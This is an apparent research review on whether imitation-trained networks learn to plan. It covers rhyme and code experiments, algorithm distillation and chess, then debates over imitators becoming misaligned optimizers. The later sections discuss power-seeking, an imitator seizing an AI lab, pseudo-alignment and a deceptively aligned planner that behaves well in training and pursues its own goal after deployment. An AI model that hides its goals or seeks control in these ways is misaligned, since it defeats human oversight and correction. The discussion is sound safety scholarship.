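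Much of what probes find may be breadcrumbs, which are features the model computes to predict the next token that also help predict later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained a simple model to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, a Google language model. Pre-cached features, which are computed for use at later tokens, contributed less to these predictions than features useful for the next token.

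*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) treated successful probes of chat models as a sign of planning, and Hanna and Ameisen checked one such case. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the end of the prompt. The researchers then replaced the activations at that point with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal did not change. The sentences also gave little sign of preparing for a particular animal, since a phrase like "a small, curious" could introduce almost any animal.

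Pre-caching differs from look-ahead. The network that saves sines stores them for later steps, but it does not represent any of its later outputs. The "accountant" features do represent a later output, but they also help with the very next token, so even myopic training would reward them. The "rabbit" features in Haiku are harder to explain as breadcrumbs. They are active at the line break, where the next word is "His", and they help to produce "like" three words after that. They may also help with "His", and nobody has compared Haiku with a myopically trained model of similar ability.

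### Rhyming without a plan

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) got a different result from a much smaller model in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They gave the first line of the same carrot couplet to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes as well as Haiku's line.

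The researchers counted a feature as evidence of planning if it passed two tests. First, it had to promote a word that would appear only later in the output. Second, suppressing it early had to change the next token, change at least one other token before the later word, and remove the later word from the output. No feature in the couplet passed both. Some features represented the sounds in "grab it", and others the idea of compulsion in "had to". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word.

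Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyming in the Qwen-3 models using 985 first lines. The largest model produced an exact rhyme in about 60% of cases. It began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the end of a line of poetry became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. Information about the rhyming sound then passed to the second line and helped select its last word. This mechanism works well for rhyming, but it doesn't prepare the rest of the line.

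To test for planning directly, the researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The two larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they passed the test for forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, but not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme. When the researchers steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often after the original words and after the changed ones.

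The models did plan a short distance ahead in a few couplets. In one, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features while the models were continuing children's stories, the models sometimes added a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" when the feature was for "dream". In the best case, about 10% of the outputs made sense, contained the word, and showed that the model had adapted the preceding words to fit it.

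In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) repeated the couplet test in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, and in each family the signal was strongest in the largest model. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, so the information was specific to the poems.

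They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, so these models did not use the information present there. Patching at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, which fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen models refer back to that word when needed.

Gemma-3-27B was the only exception. Its choice of rhyme depended on the last word of the first line up to about layer 30, and on the line break after that. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of the second lines. This estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the last word to the line break.

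This resembles Haiku in where the model stores the information. But the 63% is the share of lines that ended with the other rhyming sound, whatever the final word was. Gemma might therefore store only a sound such as "-ight" at the line break and choose the word at the end of the line. To show look-ahead like Haiku's, an experimenter would also need to find that the words in the middle of the line change to suit the new ending.

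### Code before and after instruction tuning

Code is better suited to comparing a base model with its tuned version, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve and applied their two tests for planning. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The other 36 got neither label, in some cases because suppressing a feature turned the output into nonsense.

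One problem was to sort a list of pairs in Python by the second value in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the second value has index 1. Features for the later "1" were already active while the model wrote the comma after the name of the list. When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead and left out the instruction to sort by the second value.

The base model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been randomly distributed among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planned problems only about 1.3% of the time. Instruction tuning therefore seems to help with problems that involve planning, although those problems may simply be harder.

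The base model also planned, but sometimes badly. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, both versions had features for a "2" that belongs in the correct formula. The base model also had features for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it produced the correct one. Another problem was to arrange digits to form the largest possible number. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned to use Python's "max" function and never sorted them. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that pretraining has already produced.

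This is the most direct evidence that imitation alone can produce look-ahead in a language model, but it comes from a small set of problems, and some of the features may not be plans. In the sorting and tetrahedral examples, the earliest planning feature was in the network's first layer. The tetrahedral one was active on the word "find" in the problem statement, long before the formula. The first layer comes before the network has done much to combine information from across the problem, so a feature there could affect the later "2" for some reason other than planning. Nainani and colleagues also found features that passed both tests even though most of the words they promoted were unrelated to the task.

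### Larger models and harder tasks

Within a family of models, signs of planning generally increase with size. Examples are the choice of article in Qwen-3, how well the rhyme can be decoded at the line break, and how much myopic training hurts performance. Size does not explain the differences between families, though, since Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* likewise found that probe results improved with size within each of four families, but not across families.

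Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each construction needs its own mechanism. A network may therefore learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss. They also note that pretraining always supplies the correct earlier words, which Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed for the failure on star-shaped graphs. A network that fails to predict "an" still receives "an" before it predicts "accountant". Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would make it continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. This could partly explain why Haiku plans its rhymes and most of the open models do not, but so could differences in size, data and design.

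How far ahead a network's activations carry information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the computation before each output carries about later tokens. In networks trained on strings from artificial grammars, this information was mostly about the next few tokens. In networks trained to find paths, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for tokens further ahead, including when the networks were trained only on next-token prediction. Like probing, this measurement does not show whether the network uses the information.

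None of these experiments shows a language model comparing several complete continuations within its activations. Tests of written answers suggest that this kind of exploration may not improve with model size as other abilities do. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates operational ability, or reasoning about actions, from the ability to explore the many combinations of states those actions could lead to. Operational ability rose steeply with model size, with an estimated coefficient of 4.34, compared with only 0.07 for exploration. Prompting the models to reason in steps also improved operational ability but not exploration.

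## Imitators that outperform the agents they copied

Krueger's argument also allows for an imitator that plans better than its demonstrator, if training recovers the demonstrator's planning but not the limits on it. Some imitators have outperformed the agents they copied. One learned new tasks from less experience than the learning agents in its training data had needed. Others learned to imitate the games of weak chess players and then played better than any of them. Neither result is good evidence of better planning, although in the first case the imitator may have acquired a different kind of optimization procedure.

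### Copying an agent while it learns

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to copy agents that were still learning. One of their tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts each 20-step episode in the centre and earns a reward when it reaches the goal. It sees only its own coordinates, so it has to find the goal by trial and error.

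The researchers first trained reinforcement-learning agents, each from scratch on a single task. They recorded each agent's observations, actions and rewards in order, from the start of training to the end, which gave them 2,000 learning histories. They then cut out stretches covering several episodes and trained the transformer to predict each action from what came before it. This is behavioural cloning with earlier episodes included in the input. Because the recorded agents improve over time, the network must infer how good an agent is at that point, and what it will do better next, to predict its actions accurately.

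For the test, the researchers fixed the transformer's weights and gave it a new task with an empty history. The actions it chose and the rewards it received became the history for its next predictions. Its scores rose from episode to episode in every environment, including a maze it saw only as images. In the grid environments it eventually did as well as a network trained directly on reward for a billion steps, and in the image maze it came within 13%.

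The transformer also needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied, though that algorithm's final performance was slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the transformer's speed to how they recorded the data. The source algorithm ran up to 100 copies of an agent in parallel and pooled what they learned, while the transformer learned from the record of one copy at a time. If 100 copies need a million steps in total to master a task, each copy's record covers the whole improvement in 10,000 steps, and a network that imitates such records learns to improve at that pace.

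Keeping only every tenth episode from a single-agent source, which shortened 2,000 episodes to 200, produced a similar gain. However, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that learning becomes unstable when the histories are too sparse. The transformer also had the advantage of earlier training on many related tasks, while the source started each task untrained.

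The source agents didn't plan. They chose actions from learned habits or learned estimates of value, without simulating what would follow, so their histories contained no look-ahead for the transformer to recover. It might instead have recovered their way of improving through trial and error. Its faster learning is therefore not a sign that it plans further ahead.

### Two controls and a simpler rule

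Two controls show what the transformer needed to improve. The first shortened its context, the stretch of history it can use. Some improvement appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. With a shorter context, the transformer loses the evidence from the previous episode before it can use it.

The second control kept the long context but took all the training data from agents that had finished learning. In three of the four main environments, the resulting network's performance stayed flat or got worse. It improved slightly on a task where the agent has to find a key and then a door, because random starting positions sometimes put it next to the key. When both networks started with the history of a half-trained agent, the one trained on experts stayed near that agent's level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until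 it was nearly optimal.

These controls show that the transformer uses its history and that the history has to include learning, but not that the transformer learned a general learning algorithm. The LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* suggests a much simpler rule: if an earlier episode ended in a reward, go back to where it ended, and otherwise move more or less at random. In Dark Room the goal stays in the same place for the whole test, so after one success no learning algorithm could do better than this rule.

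The rule also accounts for both controls. A network with a short context no longer has access to the steps that show where it found the reward. A network trained only on experts gets a reward in every training episode, so it never has to learn what to do without one. The post does not test this explanation, but the rule shows how little the task requires.

One of Laskin and colleagues' experiments does rule out the cruder explanation that the transformer had memorized where rewards usually are. The task was to choose among ten options, and the odd-numbered ones usually gave rewards during training. At test time the even-numbered ones usually did, and the transformer still learned to choose them nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. It was clearly responding to the rewards in its history, but a network that simply repeated whatever had been rewarded would also do that.

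A better test would use a task on which the simple rule fails. By the post's standard, a network trained only on Dark Room that then learned to collect keys and unlock boxes would be strong evidence for a learned optimizer. A test could also move the goal partway through. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that histories from unchanging tasks may train a network to keep relying on whatever worked before. Such a network would keep returning to the old location, whereas a more general learner would start exploring again once the rewards stopped.

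*Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) identifies another weakness that imitators copy from their source algorithms. The source algorithms change their behaviour gradually, so they repeat poor actions for some time after discovering better ones. Son and colleagues therefore trained the transformer to predict the results of actions as well as the actions themselves. Before each move, it samples several actions, predicts the next observation and future rewards for each, and can simulate the most promising options further ahead. The researchers report better results from fewer interactions than with imitation alone. Planning helped this imitator outperform its source, but the researchers had programmed the search.

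### Three weak players and one good move

The chess case is simpler because the gain comes from changing how the networks choose moves after training. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the text of Lichess games, capping the players' ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500 for each network. The networks never saw a board and received no rewards. They did not exceed their players' ratings when they sampled moves from their predicted probabilities, as is usual. When they nearly always chose the most probable continuation, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

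A setting called temperature, written τ, controls this. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the options that were already most likely.

Suppose three equally weak players reach the same position. Each finds the winning move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't. An imitator trained equally on all three learns the average of their move probabilities. The table gives the probability of each move in per cent.

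| | Winning move | Mistake A | Mistake B | Mistake C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Third player | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Imitator, τ = 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Imitator, τ = 0.5 | 57 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Imitator, τ = 0.25 | 84 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Imitator, τ close to 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, each of the three players prefers a different mistake to the winning move. Because the winning move is the only one they share, it has the highest average probability, and at a low temperature the imitator plays it every time. The imitator does this without looking further ahead than the players did.

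At a temperature of 1, the imitator does only as well as the players do on average. Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds generally if the imitator exactly reproduces the players' average move probabilities and every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. Its expected score then can't be higher than the best player's. At a low temperature, the imitator can do better than the players it copied, even if it copied only one. If a player finds the best move 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 30 bad moves, each bad move gets only about 2.3%, so an imitator that always picks this player's most common move plays perfectly.

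Temperature applies only after the network has calculated its probabilities. Given the same text, the network performs the same forward pass at every temperature, so lowering it cannot make the network look further ahead. The network may still use look-ahead to calculate those probabilities, as Leela's network does, but that would not explain why it outperforms the players it imitates only at low temperatures.

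Zhang and colleagues also measured where the gain comes from, using the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the network's average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, which is consistent with the network avoiding occasional blunders. The researchers say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors".

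### When the vote goes wrong

A vote removes only the errors that players do not share. If all three players in the example made mistake A 60% of the time, the imitator would make it 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature close to zero, where it would play worse than any of them. If none of them ever found the winning move, that move's average probability would be zero, and changing the temperature could not raise it.

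The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its training data were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players' moves varied less as the rating limit rose. The researchers argue that a player rated 1000 may play much like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the difference between 1500 and 2000 is not just carelessness. They present this as a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that the network, which is small and has to reconstruct the board from text, reached its own limit at about that level.

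The same effect appears in networks meant to imitate players of a particular strength. *Otter* (2026) describes a predictor of human moves that systematically underpredicts blunders, and attributes this to training that favours the most common move. But a network could correctly give a blunder a probability of 10% without ever ranking it first. A program that always plays the top-ranked move would never make that blunder, and would therefore be stronger than the players it imitates.

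Razlighi and colleagues tried an explicit vote with their image generators, which can propose different moves for the same puzzle when they start from different random noise. The most frequent proposal was the right move in 63.8% of 1,000 puzzles, compared with 63.0% for a one-step reading of the network's output. They note that this kind of extra computation can only select among moves the network already proposes.

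Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the vote on factual knowledge. They created simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts about a fictional world and held false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on text from 100 of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 are divided among many wrong ones. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert.

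Abreu and colleagues also describe how an imitator can do better without a vote, if experts mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each answer 90% of the questions in their own field correctly and 30% in the other's, for an average of 60%. If each writes nine tenths of the text on their own field, an imitator that copies the text as it stands will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, because the experts no longer contribute equally to every topic. (An input for the player's rating, like Maia-3's, similarly lets a user ask for the stronger players' moves.)

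An imitator can answer questions that none of its sources could. In Abreu and colleagues' last experiment, each question required two facts known to different experts. The model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which words occur together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% correctly. This ability is new, but it consists of joining two known facts and did not require the model to compare possible courses of action.

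### Training data that show improvement

Laskin and colleagues' results suggest that an imitator might acquire an optimization procedure from training histories, but only if the histories include failures as well as successes and cover many tasks, and the context is long enough to connect a failure with the change that followed it. The key-and-door task has 6,561 versions. Networks trained on 18 or fewer did not improve on new versions, those trained on between 37 and 151 improved a little, and the best networks were trained on 1,212 or 2,424.

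This fits the argument from description length. Recording where the key and the door are takes about 13 bits per version, so a network can memorize 18 versions in about 230 bits. Memorizing 2,424 versions would take about 31,000 bits, and a general rule for using rewards becomes short by comparison. But the shortest general rule may still be to return to wherever a reward appeared, in which case more versions of the same task would not produce anything more sophisticated.

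Most records of human behaviour are less suitable. A chess game shows a player at roughly one level of skill, so a network can predict it without modelling how people improve. A record of all a player's games over several years would show improvement, but the player may have learned from books and lessons that the record leaves out.

It is also unclear how much of a learning process a network with fixed weights can imitate. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, another post on LessWrong, points out that people and learning algorithms change their own weights, perhaps over millions of steps, while a trained transformer would have to reproduce the effect in its activations alone. Its author predicts that a language model that had never encountered linear algebra could not extend the subject if given a textbook on it, because each forward pass has too few layers to build up so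 many interdependent concepts from scratch.

One commenter replies that a model could write explanations for itself and build on them in later passes, but expects this to require reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Nobody has run the experiment. Algorithm Distillation does not settle the disagreement, because its tasks require the network to remember only a few episodes.

An imitator can outperform its source because the agents' errors cancel out, because its training records were condensed, or because it follows a simple rule for repeating success, so performance alone cannot show whether it has learned an optimization procedure. A harder test would use chess positions where the players in the training data never find the winning move, since no vote among them could produce it. A network that found such moves might still be combining heuristics from different players, so researchers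 would also need to check whether its activations represent the later moves that make the winning move work.

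## From a learned planner to a misaligned optimizer

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger argues that even if an imitator learns to plan, training probably won't recover the demonstrator's planning process exactly. The imitator might therefore plan toward unintended goals, which could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or have limited wants, and a network trained to imitate that person may infer the same kind of planning without the limit.

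Few people dispute that the copy will be inexact, since every network described so far makes errors, but people disagree about what kind of errors to expect and how much harm they could do.

### Planning without the demonstrator's limits

Suppose a demonstrator collects one coin per step. She could instead spend 12 steps making a tool that lets her collect five coins per step. If she only looks ten steps ahead, she never makes the tool, because she would not benefit from it within those ten steps, and after 100 steps she has 100 coins. A copy that looks ahead all 100 steps makes the tool first and collects 88 × 5 = 440 coins.

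Making the tool is an instrumental goal for the copy, meaning that the copy pursues it only because it helps with something else. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a planner that looks far enough ahead might seek them. Removing a limit on what a planner wants can also lead it to seek more. Someone who wants a million dollars and has no use for more would prefer a certain million to a 50% chance of ten million. A copy that values every additional dollar equally would take the gamble, because it is worth five million on average.

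Krueger acknowledges that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless and says he is uncertain how much the problem matters. A copy that acts at random 5% of the time is only a clumsier version of the demonstrator. A wrong planning horizon or goal is more worrying, because it pushes many choices in the same direction and a better planner would act on it more effectively.

The known errors of networks that look ahead don't suggest that they plan too much. When Leela's policy network overrides a winning sacrifice, it is more cautious than the search it copies, and the language model that Xu and colleagues tested on unusually deep star graphs mostly stopped reasoning backwards too soon. But these tasks are narrow and give a network no opportunity to seek resources or influence.

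### Cohen's reply in numbers

Michael Cohen discussed the argument with Krueger online before he and Marcus Hutter published their own paper about it. He first took the worry to be that a network might learn how people plan before it learns what they want. Such a network would plan like a person towards goals that were only roughly human, and Cohen did not think this would cause a catastrophe. Krueger agreed about that case, but he was worried about superhuman planning, because a planner without human limitations is presumably simpler to describe.

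Cohen answers this by imagining a Bayesian predictor. It first gives each hypothesis about the demonstrator a probability, favoring simpler ones, and then adjusts those probabilities by how well each hypothesis predicts the recorded actions. One family of hypotheses treats the demonstrator as a superhuman planner with some goal. For most goals, that planner would try to take over the world or do something similarly drastic. Nobody in the training data does this, so the predictor quickly rejects the whole family. A hypothesis that combines ordinary human planning with a slightly wrong goal might survive longer, but it is much less dangerous.

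To see how quickly evidence can outweigh simplicity, suppose that a powerful planner takes 40 fewer bits to describe than a realistic model of a human chess player. If each bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, the planner starts out about a trillion times as probable. Suppose also that the planner gives each move the person makes a probability of 0.20, while the human model gives it 0.30. After n moves, the odds in favour of the planner are

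log₂(odds) = 40 − n · log₂(0.30/0.20) ≈ 40 − 0.585n

| Moves observed | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 trillion to 1 for the planner |
| 30 | 5.7 million to 1 for the planner |
| 60 | 30 to 1 for the planner |
| 69 | 1.3 to 1 for the human model |
| 100 | 370,000 to 1 for the human model |

The planner loses its lead after 69 moves, or about two games of chess. This is equivalent to the description-length comparison. The planner takes 40 fewer bits to describe, but each recorded move takes 0.585 more bits to encode than under the human model.

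The hypotheses Cohen had in mind should fail even faster. If a planner trying to take over the world assigns an ordinary human action a probability of one in a million, and the human model still assigns it 0.30, the planner's 40-bit lead disappears after three such actions.

### When both planners fit the data

Evidence can only separate hypotheses that make different predictions. Suppose every training episode of the coin game ends after ten steps. Making the tool takes 12, so neither a ten-step planner nor an unbounded one would start on it. The two give the same predictions in every episode, so their relative odds never change. If it takes 8 bits to write down the ten-step limit, the unbounded planner is 256 times as probable as the ten-step one, both before training and after a million episodes. Developers might discover the difference only when they ran the imitator for 100 steps and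 it began by making the tool.

This is a case of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment. Collecting as many coins as possible in the next ten steps and collecting as many as possible overall are different objectives, but they agree on all the training data.

The example depends on nothing carrying over from one episode to the next. If the demonstrator could keep a half-finished tool, the unbounded planner would predict that she works on it, and every episode in which she didn't would be evidence against that planner. Ordinary life is more like this version, since someone who spends the day writing short e-mails could use any of them to start a scheme that pays off years later, but rarely does. Records of short tasks can therefore be evidence against a planner with a long horizon, provided its long-term aims would have changed what it did during those tasks.

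The example also assumes the unbounded planner is simpler. This is plausible for a computer program, because removing a limit can make the code shorter. But in a network with a fixed number of layers, looking further ahead usually takes more computation, so a short horizon may be simpler. Such a network could still favour distant consequences without simulating them if it learned to treat money or influence as valuable in itself, or it could write out a long plan over many forward passes.

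### A stage of too much planning

Krueger called Cohen's argument very good and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. But he was imagining a learner more like a deep neural network than a Bayesian predictor. He pictured its training as a series of "aha" moments, in which it finds a very general explanation of the data, mixed with something more like memorization of the cases that don't fit. The network might learn to plan in one such moment and learn only later that people plan with limits, heuristics and flaws, which would leave a "dangerous window of time" in between.

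For the Bayesian predictor in the chess example, this window lasts 68 moves. Nobody can calculate it for a neural network, which doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with exact probabilities. In the star-graph experiments, the networks guessed for a while and then suddenly learned the whole backward procedure, which fits part of Krueger's account. The experiments do not show a network that plans further ahead than its demonstrator and then learns to stop.

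During such a stage in ordinary behavioural cloning, the network predicts the demonstrator's recorded actions, and nobody carries out its predictions. Too much planning could still do harm if developers stopped training too early, if they let the partly trained imitator act, or if the planner found a way to avoid being corrected by later training.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that the correction might never come. Once training has produced a rough agent, further training can improve its predictions by making its values more human or by making it better at working out what a human would do. The participant thought the second more likely, which would leave a more capable agent whose values were still not human. However, an agent that uses accurate knowledge of people only to predict them would only do things a person would do. It is dangerous only if its own values affect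 its output at some point, and whenever that happens during training, the loss rises.

### Whether anyone could tell the copy from the person

In a comment on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Jessica Taylor suggested starting instead from a *discriminator*, a second model that tries to tell the imitator's actions from the person's. Some training methods directly aim to produce an imitator that the discriminator can't tell from the person. If the person would accept correction from others but the imitator would resist it, their actions would differ, and the discriminator could detect the difference.

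Taylor gives the example of a person who could seize an AI laboratory by force but never does in the training data. Even a fairly simple discriminator should recognise that this person probably wouldn't do it in a new situation either. She accepts that this needs an argument that the discriminator's judgment stays accurate outside the training data, and that an imitator might take control in less obvious ways. A discriminator might then need access to the imitator's internal states. Taylor suggests that recognising a harmful plan is no harder than devising one, so a discriminator at least as capable as the imitator should be able to recognise the imitator's harmful plans. She expects the real problems with imitation to be subtler than an imitator that misunderstands how a person decides and then seeks power.

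Krueger replied that he did not expect anyone working to a deadline to build an imitator that an idealized discriminator could not tell from a human. He was concerned with what might go wrong in practice if people tried to build imitators of humans in the coming decades.

The ordinary imitation loss provides a weaker version of Taylor's guarantee. Suppose a person never seizes the laboratory, and an imitator seizes it in 2% of episodes but otherwise matches the person perfectly. The imitator's average loss per episode exceeds the minimum by −log 0.98, or about 0.02. Conversely, an imitator whose loss is within 0.02 of the minimum can't give more than 2% of its probability to things the person never does. Training therefore pushes against such behaviour, but developers could easily miss it. They don't know the minimum loss, because it depends on how unpredictable the person is. To have a 95%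 chance of seeing the imitator seize the laboratory at least once, they would need to watch about 150 episodes, or about three million if the rate were one in a million.

The calculation also covers only the situations in the training data. One way to deal with new situations is to let the imitator hand decisions back to the demonstrator. For such an imitator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. The imitator starts with no knowledge, but its requests for help quickly become less frequent. This result comes close to the guarantee that Taylor wanted, and it doesn't require anyone to list the dangerous events in advance. However, it applies to a theoretical learner with a demonstrator on call, whereas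 ordinary behavioural cloning learns from a fixed set of records.

### The published case against Krueger's conclusion

In 2025, *AI Magazine* published Cohen and Hutter's reply to Krueger and to five other arguments that imitation learning could lead to human extinction. They begin with the premises that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that gained control and then let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. Because the imitator is trained to imitate well, they say, anyone arguing for the opposite conclusion has to justify each step with great care.

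They restate Krueger's argument as follows. Acting optimally is often a simpler idea than acting as a person would. At some point, an imitator may model certain human actions as optimal for some goal, because that is the simplest description of them. In similar situations it would then act optimally instead of like a person, and the optimal way to achieve a goal is usually to gain control over humanity first and then direct all available resources to the goal.

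Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. Even if every recorded action in a few kinds of situation happened to be optimal, a model that acted like an optimal planner in those situations and like a person in the rest would be more complicated than one that acted like a person throughout. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this added complexity, but they doubt that anyone could assemble one, because people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal.

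Such datasets do exist for narrow tasks. For example, a path-finding program can generate any number of shortest routes through mazes, and Krueger's argument covers demonstrators of this kind too. But an imitator that recovers optimal planning from these routes has learned to find shortest paths, and nothing in its data suggests taking control of anything outside the maze.

According to Cohen and Hutter, the argument seems plausible only because it uses "competence" in two senses. The first is sensible, high-quality, goal-directed behaviour, which resembles some of what people do and might be a good simple model of the data. The second, which is the only dangerous one, is taking over the world to be certain of reaching a goal, and no one has ever done that. They point out that even very thorough human work, such as manufacturing ever smaller computer chips, is easy to tell apart from a takeover.

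They also consider an intuition that they don't attribute to Krueger, that human planning and optimal planning may be so similar that a network learns the wrong one, just as a small edit to a program can change what it does. They answer that if a small edit would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it. This is convincing when the edit would improve predictions on the training data, but in the ten-step coin game nothing in the data would lead a learner to add the missing limit. Their answer is therefore stronger for records of people in varied, open-ended situations than for short, closed tasks.

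### Containing a planner and acting on its plans

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point on Twitter in 2023 about systems that imitate humans. He wrote that a system that can simulate a person doing mathematics or working out how to reach a goal has, somewhere inside it, "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning". As Cohen and Hutter present the argument, this reasoning then leads to the conclusion that gaining control over humans is the best way to achieve its ends. They object that predicting people only requires the kind of reasoning people do, which is fairly good but a bit lazy.

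Their more basic objection is that Yudkowsky's point establishes that a planning routine exists, but not that the network would carry out its plans. Such a routine takes a goal, the available actions and their effects as inputs, and returns a plan. Suppose the goal is to manufacture computers, and the available actions are keystrokes that send emails and move money between bank accounts. The routine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers will be manufactured unless something types those keys.

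A network can therefore contain a planner that doesn't direct its output. For example, a chess imitator might be trained on the games of many people, including a father who lets his daughter win. When predicting his moves against her, it might use a planner to find moves that lose convincingly. When predicting his moves at the club, it might use the same planner to find winning moves. In each case, the network gives the planner the father's goal for that game, and a later step uses the planner's result to predict his move. A network directed by a planner with its own goal, such as winning, would play to win against the daughter too.

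The distinction matters less once developers connect an imitator to the outside world. If software types whatever the network predicts an employee would type, plans made inside the network may well have effects, but they will be plans the employee would probably have made. Krueger's conclusion requires the network to use the planner with an unintended goal or horizon and then act on the result.

A planner could also help with prediction itself. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that predicting very well may require deciding where to direct attention and what to think about next. A planner making these decisions would aim for an accurate prediction, and if it pursued that goal without limits, it might try to take over the world to get more resources for it. Cohen and Hutter note that making an accurate prediction is quite a short-term goal, but their main reply is about what the planner would know.

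To choose an action, the planner needs a model of what its actions do, and two models fit everything that has happened so far. In the simpler one, its choices affect which calculations the network performs, and everything ends when the prediction comes out. In the more complicated one, its choices change the state of a physical computer on Earth, which could affect the world in other ways. Both fit because computers are built so that a calculation affects nothing outside the computer until it produces its output. The planner should therefore adopt the simpler model, and a planner with only that model would have no reason to take over the world.

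Cohen and Hutter reply to the objection that a network already needs a good understanding of the Earth, including its computers, to predict people. They say this understanding doesn't tell the planner what would happen if it made a different choice. To include the effects of its choices, the model would need an additional part that nothing the planner has observed supports. A preference for simplicity, which Krueger sees as a source of the danger, therefore reduces the danger here. The reply is weaker if developers keep training a network on records of what happened after it acted, because those records would show that its outputs have effects.

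### A planner that hides its goal

If a planner with its own goal arose during training, it might survive by hiding that goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. The learned optimizer predicts that training would change it if it behaved badly, so it behaves well until training ends. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter constructed a version for imitation. In their version, one part of the network predicts what a person would do, and a planner decides whether to output that prediction. The planner always outputs it during training, but pursues its own goal after deployment.

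Such a planner would have to know that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training affect how its parameters change, and that its outputs after deployment affect the world. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation training gives it no reason to form these beliefs, because nothing that happens after a prediction can make that prediction more accurate. Language models learn a lot about AI training from their text, but a network can represent those facts without applying them to its own outputs, and on Cohen and Hutter's account, training doesn't reward applying them that way.

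They also argue that training would tend to remove the planner. During training, the planner only ever approves the imitation, so replacing it with a fixed connection would leave the output unchanged and free parameters that the network could use to predict better. They say this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the design of the network and becomes more complicated when the same weights do several jobs.

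That complication matters if Krueger is right that a good imitator needs a planner. Training would then preserve most of the planning machinery because prediction depends on it, and a deceptive planner would need only a separate goal and a way to decide when to act on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that training also degrades unused functions in shared weights. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both the subjects of pictures and the artists of recordings, then gets worse at recognising the artists if training continues with pictures alone. It is unknown how quickly training would degrade a hidden goal.

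### What people would do with total power

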